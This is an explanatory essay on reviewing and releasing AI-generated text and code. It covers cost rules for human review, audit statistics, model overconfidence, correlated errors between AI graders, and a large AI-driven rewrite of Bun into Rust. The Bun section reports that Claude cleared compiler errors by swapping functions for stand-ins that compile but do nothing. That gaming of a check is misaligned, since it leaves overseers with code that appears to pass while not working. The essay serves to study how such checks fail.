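# Review and release of AI-generated work when speed matters

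## What a release gate is, and what AI-generated work changes

A release gate is a check that an output must pass before an organisation publishes it, merges it into a product or shows it to users. Examples include an editor's reading of an article before it goes to print, the tests a program must pass before it ships, and a referee's report on a paper submitted to a journal. These checks developed when people wrote every article, proof and program, and other people could more or less keep up with reading them. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code on request, can produce more than an organisation's staff can read. Organisations that use them have to decide what may go out unread and which checks should replace human reading. The errors at stake are mostly ordinary ones, such as a wrong date, a bug or a step in a proof that does not follow.

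### The terms, in one example

Suppose a software company uses a model to write 1,000 customer help pages, and 50 of them contain a factual error. Before publication, every page goes through an automated check, meaning a test, rule, classifier or proof checker that passes or flags an output without a person reading it. Here, the check is a script that compares each price and date on the page with the company's database.

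The script flags 70 pages, of which 40 are wrong. The other 30 are false alarms, sound pages that mention an old price on purpose, and somebody has to spend time clearing them. The script catches 40 of the 50 defective pages, so its detection rate, the share of defective outputs that a check catches, is 80 percent. It misses the other ten, perhaps because they send the customer to a menu that no longer exists, which the script cannot detect. If nothing else stops them, they become escaped errors, defects that pass every check and reach readers or users.

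The company might add human review, in which a person reads the output before release and can stop it. Sign-off is the recorded decision of a named person who is responsible for the release. An organisation can have either without the other. The head of support may sign off on all 1,000 pages after reading six, or a team of editors may read and correct every page without anyone being named as responsible for the decision to publish.

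If a company releases N outputs, a share p of them is defective and its checks catch a share d of the defects, then N × p × (1 − d) errors escape. For 1,000 pages, with 5% defective and 80% of defects caught, that is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2, or ten errors. With the same model and checks, 8,000 pages would produce 80 escaped errors. In practice a company rarely knows p or d, because its checks did not find the errors that escaped. It can only measure a detection rate against defects it already knows about.

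Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. Its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective estimate that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. The company's engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so the sample was a hard one. The essay gives no false-alarm rate, and a detection rate means little without one, because a check that flags everything catches every defect.

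### Finished items, merged code and live answers

What a gate can do depends on whether there is anything to examine before release. A finished item, such as an article, a report, a proof or a help page, exists in full and will not change, so a person could read all of it if the organisation were willing to wait and pay. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, reported that the company's marketing teams had used its models to make thousands of variations of their advertising material for one product launch, work that would once have taken weeks. Someone could have looked at each variation before it ran, but Pichai does not say how many were checked.

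Code that a company merges into a product also exists before release, but reading it is a less reliable check because a change can look correct and still fail when combined with the rest of the program. Engineers can also run the code, however. According to Anthropic's essay, code is good when it works and when another engineer can understand it and build on it. Tests can check whether it works, at least for the cases someone thought to test. It is harder to automate a check of whether another engineer could build on it. This matters because later code will depend on what the company merges today, and a mistake gets harder to remove the longer it stays.

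A chatbot writes its reply when the customer asks, and the customer sees it seconds later, so there is nothing to review in advance. The organisation can only approve the system that will produce the reply: the model, its instructions, its filters and its results on trial questions. There are also too many replies for people to read each one before release. According to Pichai, Google's models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect to them directly. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Much of that text is sent in by customers, but if only a tenth of it were answers, reading them as they were produced would still take about five million people, each reading 240 words a minute without a break.

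One company can easily face all of this at once. The software firm in the example has help pages, code for the site that displays them, and quite possibly a chat assistant that uses them to answer questions. An editor's approval of a help page doesn't cover the assistant's paraphrase of it.

### Volume

Google and Anthropic have published self-reported figures for how much of their code AI writes. Pichai said in April 2026 that 75 percent of new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

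Neither figure transfers well to other firms. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude, but its executives have also quoted a looser estimate of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code*, collected similar claims from about a dozen companies, ranging from 20 to 30 percent at Microsoft to 84 percent at the financial firm Chime, and warned that some refer to new code and others to shipped code or to work that AI merely assisted. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called Pichai's accompanying claims about speed "pretty impossible to fact-check". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* points out that the share for the industry as a whole has not been measured. The closest figure it gives comes from a survey by Sonar, which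 sells code-checking tools. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

For a release gate, the total amount of code matters more than the share written by AI. A firm could go from no AI-written code to 80 percent and still give its reviewers the same amount to read. At Anthropic, however, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company rightly cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the lines whether or not they were worth writing. Anthropic reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". It also cites the traffic on GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, which rose from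 about one billion commits, or saved changes, in the whole of 2025 to 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. The number of people who can read code has not grown at anything like that rate, and each of them can take in only so much.

Research papers show a milder version. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They treated an author as having adopted AI tools from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical traces of AI writing, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no traces. Adopters posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent more on SSRN (social sciences and law). The researchers do not claim that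 the tools caused the whole increase, since scientists who were about to have a productive year may have been the ones who tried them. Their data stop in June 2024, several generations of models ago.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), however, concludes that the systemic effect on research "remains limited". It infers this from features of scientific writing, including the range of vocabulary and the density of technical terms, and it accepts that the tools have made individual scientists more productive. Both findings can be true, because editors can receive many more papers even if the character of science stays much the same.

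### Effort, polish and repetition

The effort of producing work used to filter some of it out before it reached a release gate. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication whose volume the labour of writing once limited, with evidence up to August 2026 for each. They include letters to the editor, submissions to academic journals, patent applications, peer reviews and pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to open-source software. The evidence varies in quality, so Narayanan grades it and flags claims that come from vendors or that he could not verify. In one of the better-supported items, a sales magazine reports that a Californian security firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

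Narayanan writes about what arrives at an organisation from outside, but the same friction also operated inside organisations, where its loss is easier to overlook. An employee who spent a day writing a help page had necessarily read it, and would probably not have spent the day on a page that nobody needed. Writing the page therefore included a first review that nobody recorded. A generated page has not had that review, so a company that replaces its writer but keeps its editor goes from two readers to one, even if its written procedure hasn't changed.

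The remaining reader also has fewer clues to a work's quality. Clear, elaborate prose used to be a rough sign that somebody had taken care, and Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They scored the complexity of each preprint's prose by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among preprints with no trace of AI writing, but a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal. Publication is a crude measure of merit, but because the two datasets agree, the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain the result.

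In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that cover letters became a weaker signal to employers when applicants could generate them with AI. They analysed about five million letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, from before and after April 2023, when the site gave some members a button that writes a letter to fit the job. Before the button, letters that closely matched the job description tended to get a reply from the employer. Afterwards, the correlation between a close match and a reply fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart from the generated ones, so applicants who still wrote their own lost the credit for it. Employers relied more on an applicant's record on the site instead. Kusumegi and colleagues fear a similar shift among journal editors, towards judging a paper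 by its authors' names and institutions.

The right reviewer can still reject plausible work quickly. In an essay carried by the technology publisher O'Reilly, the writer had an AI system produce a complete research paper, with experiments it had actually run and a bibliography of mostly real works. The writer thought the paper was bad and guessed that a specialist would need two or three minutes to recognize this, but considerably longer to explain its main flaws. This is one person's guess about one paper, but even at that speed, rejecting thousands of such papers, which cost almost nothing to make, would take a lot of specialists' time.

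A model can repeat one mistake across fifty pages, whereas fifty people would tend to make different ones. Suppose that all 50 bad help pages give the same wrong refund deadline because the model drew on an outdated policy document. The repetition makes the pages easier to fix. An editor who reads 60 of the 1,000 pages at random has a better than 90 percent chance of seeing at least one bad page, and an editor who recognises the error can correct all 50 by tracing it to its source. But the script's 80 percent detection rate came from a mixture of errors, so it is a poor guide to how many of these pages the script will catch. The script flags all 50 if the database holds the correct deadline and passes them all if it holds the old one, in which case every customer who looks up refunds gets the same wrong answer.

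### "A human is involved"

Pichai described Google's code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* described it as reviewed by human developers. The two descriptions may refer to the same practice, but an engineer can approve a change after reading every line, looking at the test results, or only glancing at the summary. Pichai does not specify which in his post. He does describe engineers "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces", which seems to make line-by-line reading the least likely of the three.

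Human review, as defined above, requires a person to read the output itself before release and to be able to stop it. Someone who wrote the prompt is involved but may never have seen the result. A support team that reads customers' complaints sees the errors only after release. A proofreader whose comments go into a file while the page publishes on a timer has read the page but cannot stop it. All three would satisfy a policy that requires "human involvement" in every release, but none of them is a gate. Nobody can review a chatbot's live answers to this standard, so a company that promises human oversight of its chatbot must mean something else, such as reading a sample of conversations afterwards. Vague terms like "involvement" and "oversight" are also convenient when a rival may publish first.

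In the cover-letter study, a person chose to send every letter and was free to edit it first. But Cui and colleagues inferred from the time between the click on the AI tool and the submission that most workers sent the AI draft with little or no change. Some of them may have read it and found nothing to fix. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference of about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Editing may not account for all of that difference, because workers may take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

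## Deciding which outputs a person must check

An organisation that cannot read everything it generates has to sort its outputs before anyone has read them. It usually sorts them by how much harm an error would do, whether it could undo that harm, and how easily someone could confirm that the output is correct. If a shop's website gives the wrong colour for a lamp, a few customers return the lamp and the shop fixes the page in a minute. If a newspaper's phone alert names the wrong man as a murder suspect, the harm is large and the paper cannot take the alert back from people who have read it. The effort of checking varies just as widely. A computer can re-add a column of figures almost instantly, but a lawyer who wants to verify a summary of a 300-page judgment has to read the judgment.

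### Two policies for code

Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* is a developer's account of how one client team at a software consultancy now decides which code changes need human review. An AI tool's approval is enough to merge any change except those to models and APIs, which a person must always review. A model here is presumably a data model, which defines the records a program stores, and an API is the interface through which other programs use it. The team requires human review for these changes because it considers them the most important and the hardest to reverse. For example, if a program saves customers' addresses in the wrong form for a month, those records stay wrong even after the code is fixed.

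For other significant changes to the program's logic, the author decides whether to wait for a colleague, on the assumption that the team can fix such mistakes later. This is the weakest part of the policy, because the author usually wants the change merged and is poorly placed to notice their own oversights. Everyone on the team is still notified of every change and can choose to read it. The team also wants better automated tests, since the ones that exercise the whole program are too unreliable to depend on. The developer wrote less than a week after the announcement, was more concerned than excited, and had no results to report. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Shevchenko similarly proposed that the owners of a piece of code rely on AI review alone and just notify the other owners, though he thought this would work well only in small teams.

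*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Some code goes to a person however safe it looks, including open-source code and code covered by the American law on financial reporting. A statistical model ranks all other changes by their predicted chance of causing trouble, chiefly a failure in a live service. By default, an employee's change can skip the usual wait for a reviewer only if it ranks among the safest 5 percent. A change from one of Meta's AI "runbooks", which are standard instructions for a narrow job such as deleting unused code, must rank among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if the runbook is on an approved list. An AI reviewer must also read the change and find no sign of risk.

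Meta can treat AI-written code more leniently than an employee's because a runbook does the same job again and again and so builds a relevant track record, while an employee's next change may be nothing like the last. To qualify, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by human reviewers and some minimum number of merged changes over the previous 60 days.

Engineers later reversed the changes RADAR handled a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR handles only changes that looked safe to begin with, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. The ranking model also misses some changes that cause incidents. In an illustrative setting they describe, it flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes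 and catches 60 percent of all the changes that cause incidents, which would leave the other 40 percent among the changes that looked safer.

### When review pays for itself

Both policies rely on judgement to decide which outputs need review, and a simple calculation can make that judgement explicit. As before, p is the share of outputs that are defective and d is the detection rate, here the reviewer's. L is the loss from an escaped error, c is the cost of the review, and w is the cost of delay, including any loss from a rival releasing first.

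Releasing the output unread costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs c + w, and the reviewer still misses some defects, which cost another p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other, review is the cheaper course when

p × d × L > c + w

The left side is the loss the review prevents. Harm and reversibility both affect L, since an error the organisation can withdraw within the hour usually causes a smaller loss than one it can't. Ease of checking affects c and d.

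The table applies the rule to three invented outputs, assuming the reviewer catches 70 percent of defects. The break-even column gives the error rate above which review would be worthwhile.

| Output | p | L | Loss prevented (p × d × L) | Cost of review and delay (c + w) | Break-even p | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | 3% | $50 | $1.05 | $4 | 11.4% | Release unread |
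| Dosage leaflet | 0.5% | $200,000 | $700 | $140 | 0.1% | Review |
| News alert | 2% | $20,000 | $280 | $10 + $100 | 0.8% | Review |
| News alert, rival about to publish | 2% | $20,000 | $280 | $10 + $500 | 3.6% | Release unread |

A person should read the leaflet rather than the product description, even though the leaflet is six times less likely to be wrong. A second reader may also be worthwhile. After the first review, the expected loss from missed errors is still $300, and a second reader who caught 70 percent of those errors would save $210 at a cost of another $140. This assumes that the second reader is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error, which is optimistic.

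The news alert is more troubling. The draft is equally likely to be wrong in the last two rows, and an error would do the same harm to anyone it libeled. Only the cost of delay differs, and any w above $270 reverses the decision. An editor who wants to publish can easily convince himself that w is that high.

An automated check can help sort outputs for review, because p should be the error rate among the outputs that a person would read. In the help-page example, 40 of the 70 pages that the script flagged were wrong, against ten of the 930 that it passed. Suppose an error on a help page costs $50 and a review costs $4, as for the product description. Reading a flagged page prevents an average loss of $20, while reading a page that passed prevents an average loss of about 38 cents. The company should read the 70 and release the 930, accepting that ten bad pages among them will reach customers.

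The rule leaves out the reviewer's false alarms. If f is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops and H is the loss from each one, the right side needs another term, (1 − p) × f × H. For the news alert without a rival, if the editor stops one sound alert in 20 and each is worth $4,000 to the paper, the extra term is $196. The total cost rises to $306, and review costs more than it saves. On this accounting, a cautious reviewer can be worse than none, and an organisation that records only the errors its reviewers catch will not notice the losses from false alarms.

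Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every incoming part if the fraction defective times the cost of accepting a defective part exceeds the cost of inspecting one part, and otherwise inspecting none. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming's formula is the rule above, assuming that inspection is perfect and delay costs nothing. Reading a tenth of a uniform batch is therefore a poor way to protect customers, because if reading one item is worth the money, reading the others is too.

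Computer scientists reached much the same result for machines. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item, for example by passing an illegible postcode to a clerk. The system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Chow's rule applies to each item separately, while an organisation that has not read its outputs usually knows only the error rate for a whole class of them. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on. Likewise, the shop doesn't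 need to know whether 2 or 5 percent of its product descriptions are wrong, because either figure is well below 11.4 percent.

### Estimating the error rate

Organisations usually estimate p with an audit, in which someone thoroughly checks a random sample of the outputs that would otherwise be released unread. The sample has to be random. Customer complaints, for example, are a biased sample because they come only from customers who noticed an error and bothered to write. If the auditor finds 12 defective pages among 400, the estimate is 3 percent.

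Often the auditor finds nothing, and the temptation is to put p at zero. A short calculation gives a better answer. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

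If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. That is more than enough for the product descriptions, where about 30 error-free items would put the rate below break-even. The news alerts would need about 380. A company would have to read about 3,000 dosage leaflets without finding an error before it could justify leaving the rest unchecked, and most companies don't publish that many.

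The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 70 percent, the bound after 300 apparently clean items rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. So an audit should be slower and more careful than routine review, and if possible someone other than the usual reviewer should do it.

The figure 3/n is a cautious bound on p, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can cause problems in later decisions. If an audit of 300 leaflets finds nothing wrong, the bound is 1 percent. Using that as p in the cost rule gives a prevented loss of $1,400 a leaflet, twice the figure in the table. Reviewers would then check leaflets when their time might be better spent elsewhere.

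The alternative is an average estimate that combines the audit with what the organisation already knew. Laplace's rule of succession, which Baudin applies to shipments of car parts, is a simple version. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next item is defective after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2). After 300 clean leaflets that is about 0.33 percent, and the prevented loss is about $460, still well above $140. But nobody thinks a 90 percent error rate is as likely as a 1 percent rate, so the record of similar leaflets would be a better starting point.

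### Asking the model how sure it is

Audits cost money, but asking the model for its confidence in each answer costs almost nothing. That confidence is a useful estimate of p only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. An organisation that relied on these confidence figures would have expected 12 errors per 100 answers and got 21.

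The models were most overconfident on difficult questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34 percent on average, but the true chance, based on official life tables, was under 10 percent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on the full set of age-at-death questions, with average confidence within a percentage point of their accuracy.

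The problem persists in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared gap between stated confidence and result. The best two models did about as well as a human volunteer with internet access, but five did worse than if they had guessed at random and reported 25 percent confidence each time. One of the most recent models had the worst score.

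*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers 100 substantial programming tasks, which are closer than multiple-choice questions to the work that organisations release. Three models attempted the tasks and then estimated how likely the finished work was to be correct, without seeing the test results. Their estimates averaged 73, 77 and 61 percent, but they succeeded on only 35, 22 and 27 percent of the tasks, respectively.

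A model's confidence may still help to rank outputs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry. Its predictions averaged 62 percent, but it settled only nine problems, about 10 percent. It did better on the problems it was more confident about, settling 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes is a small number, and predicting success on a problem is different from judging a finished answer. Confidence also doesn't rank outputs reliably on every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could judge an author's age, and for five of them, stated confidence was no guide to correctness.

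An organisation could reasonably use a model's stated confidence to decide what its reviewers read first. To use confidence in the cost rule, the organisation would have to group outputs by confidence level, audit a random sample from each group and estimate p for each group from the audit. Even then, some errors would be hard to spot this way, because the model that copied the outdated refund deadline into 50 help pages may well report high confidence in all of them.

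### Where the rule goes wrong

An audit measures existing outputs, but the organisation wants to know about the ones it will release next. Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) treats these as separate problems. A buyer can count the defective items in a warehouse to find out what the stock is worth, but changing a process to improve future output requires knowing what causes the defects. Deming's inspection rule also assumes a stable process. Papadakis reviewed several manufacturing examples of the rule and lists as a critical assumption that the factory monitors the process continuously and keeps out any batch made while the process was out of control.

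AI-generated work often fails that condition. A company may audit its help pages in January, switch to a new model in March and keep using January's error rate. The new model may well make fewer errors, but they may be of different kinds, and reviewers could catch a different share of them. The same problem arises without a new model if the company audits short pages about passwords and then generates long ones about tax. Meta's 60-day window limits how old a runbook's record can be, but if the model was replaced yesterday, the record could still include up to 60 days of the old model's results, unless Meta restarts the count.

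L is at least as easy to get wrong, because most organisations count only their own losses and leave out those of the people who rely on the output. Even an organisation that counted everyone's losses could underestimate the average if its audit missed rare, severe errors. Suppose that 5 percent of a company's help pages contain an error, that the errors found in its audit would have cost about $20 each, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of errors. Review would then prevent an average loss of 70 cents a page, which is less than the $4 it costs to review one. But suppose also that one page in 10,000 tells customers to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, at a cost of $3 million. An audit of 300 pages has only a 3 percent chance of including such a page. If reviewers would catch 70 percent of these errors too, reviewing every page would prevent an additional average loss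 of $210 a page.

The remedy is to calculate p × d × L separately for each kind of error and add the results. This also allows for reviewers who catch nearly every spelling mistake but few dangerous instructions. However, someone has to anticipate an error like the poisonous gas and guess how often it will occur, because no affordable audit will measure it. An average loss is also a poor guide for a company with $2 million in the bank, since a single large loss could bankrupt it. For errors like these, a fixed list of outputs that always get human review, like Atomic Object's rule for models and APIs, can be the better policy. It will sometimes waste a reviewer's time, but it doesn't depend on an error rate that nobody has observed.

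## Automated checks, and code merged without a human reading it

When nobody reads an output before release, its quality depends on the model that produced it and on the automated checks it had to pass. Organisations usually run the cheapest checks first, starting with fixed rules and tests, then lookups against sources, then classifiers, and finally model graders (AI models that judge AI output). If an output must pass every check, the order makes little difference to which errors get through, but running the cheapest checks first saves money because outputs that fail them never go on to the more expensive ones.

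### What a pass establishes

A fixed rule is a condition that a computer can check exactly, for instance that no link on a help page is broken. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a shop's checkout program should return $80 for a $100 order with a 20 percent discount code. Passing this test shows that the program handles this case correctly, but it doesn't show what happens when a customer enters two codes.

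Some automated checks cover every case. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, may reject any code that tries to add a price to a date, whatever their values. But such guarantees are narrow, and code that compiles can still apply a discount twice. Similarly, a proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

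A lookup compares the claims in an output with a source, as the help-page script did with prices and dates. If the source is out of date, an output can pass and still be wrong. Lookups are also better at checking facts than meaning. If a legal memo cites a case, a lookup can confirm that the case exists and that the memo has the right year, but not that the judgment supports the claim it is cited for.

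A classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples, such as past code changes that did or didn't cause an outage, and gives each new output a score. Meta ranks code changes by risk this way. A bad score means the output resembles past failures, so a classifier is least reliable for kinds of defects missing from its examples.

An organisation can use a model grader to check almost anything, including whether a help page answers the question in its title or whether a code change does what the customer requested. This flexibility makes the grader's verdict harder to interpret, because a pass shows only that a particular model, with particular instructions, reported no fault.

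### Two checks on 10,000 items

Suppose an organisation generates 10,000 items, of which 500 are defective, and screens them with a classifier that catches 80 percent of defective items and flags 10 percent of sound ones. The classifier flags 400 defective items and 950 sound ones, so about 30 percent of its 1,350 flags are correct. It passes 8,650 items, of which 100, or about 1.2 percent, are defective.

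The organisation could lower the score at which the classifier flags an item. If the classifier then catches 90 percent of defects but flags 20 percent of sound items, it misses 50 defects instead of 100, and somebody has to deal with another 1,000 flagged items.

Alternatively, the organisation could send the 8,650 items that passed to a model grader, which also flags a tenth of sound items. If the grader catches 80 percent of the defects that the classifier missed, 20 defects get through. If it tends to miss the same kinds of defects as the classifier and catches only 30 percent of them, 70 get through.

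| Checks | Items flagged | Defective among flagged | Items passed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1,350 | 400 (30%) | 8,650 | 100 (1.2%) |
| Classifier, then a grader with different blind spots | 2,285 | 480 (21%) | 7,715 | 20 (0.3%) |
| Classifier, then a grader with similar blind spots | 2,235 | 430 (19%) | 7,765 | 70 (0.9%) |

The grader with similar blind spots flags 885 items to find 30 defects, or about one defect for every 30 items flagged. It might still catch 80 percent of defects in the vendor's demonstration, because the demonstration would include all the easy defects that the classifier already removes. The organisation needs to know the grader's detection rate on defects that the classifier misses. It can estimate this by collecting known defects, discarding those that the classifier catches and running the grader on the rest.

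One figure of this kind is Anthropic's estimate that its AI code reviewer would have caught about a third of a set of bugs that its engineers had missed. That is close to the pessimistic row of the table.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A grader model from another developer may still share the blind spots of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

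Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often two models agree on an error, because some wrong answers seem plausible to anyone. For a release gate, the reason they agree hardly matters, since the error gets through either way.

Models from the same developer, or of similar size, tended to agree more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for developer and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A company that used one to check the other would have missed almost all of these errors.

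Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to mark the others'. Such a judge misses an error when it makes the same one. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that another model gets wrong. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, the judge would miss one error in six, but at the average rate of 60 percent it would miss three in ten. The judges in the experiment overstated the accuracy of weaker models. They understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right answer as wrong. So a company that uses an old model to check a new one's work should expect false alarms.

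All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Marking against a key is also cruder than reviewing code for faults, since a model told to look for faults might recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers, which is sensible whichever method the judge uses.

### Moving Bun to Rust

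Software developers have gone further than most in releasing work that nobody has read in full, partly because they can test it by running it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his employer's product.

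Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If they release the same memory twice, or use it after releasing it, the program may crash. These bugs kept appearing in Bun, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of them before the program runs. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no time for fixes or new features, and says they would never have done it.

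Instead, he supervised about 50 agent workflows that translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust over 11 days in May 2026. In each workflow, copies of a model write, review and correct code in a loop without waiting for a person. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. The change added just over a million lines to the codebase, and the model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers.

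Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then determined how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others reviewed the translation, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They read every line before anyone had tried to compile it, because Sumner had banned slow commands so that the copies wouldn't hold each other up.

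In one case, the reviewer noticed that the new code passed a block of memory to another library to close, then released the block before the library had finished with it. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner presents this as one of many bugs the reviewers caught, but doesn't give the total or the number of false alarms.

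Fixing the way some parts of the program depended on each other then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude got rid of some by replacing the functions that caused them with stand-ins that compile but do nothing, and it added long comments to explain its workarounds. Instead of repairing these by hand, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

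The code could be merged only if it passed Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite runs 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. In the early runs, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He had also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself.

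He had read "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. That amounts to sign-off by a named engineer who had read part of the work. When he merged the code, he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it.

Bun's developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" command always runs the code inside it, while the Rust command that replaced it drops that code from the version users receive. One of the dropped lines added a file to the list that a web developer's browser needs to update a page automatically, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but failed in some projects in the version for users. Another regression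 only added a stray "r" to the displayed names of packages.

In a third case, the translation left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but the tests evidently did not. The placeholder also got through the reviews, even though a comment next to it marked it as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work.

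The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. Withholding the translator's reasoning made them less likely to be persuaded by a mistaken argument, but it couldn't correct a misunderstanding of Rust that they shared with the translator. However, a person comparing two nearly identical lines could easily have made the same mistake.

After the merge, Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings. They also began continuously fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files and code. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software to see what breaks. The fuzzing led to about 15 fixes over 100 billion runs. People review each fix, and the fixes are small enough to read.

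The 19 regressions include only those that somebody found. But the new version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Rust's protection against memory errors is incomplete because about 4 percent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations it can't verify.

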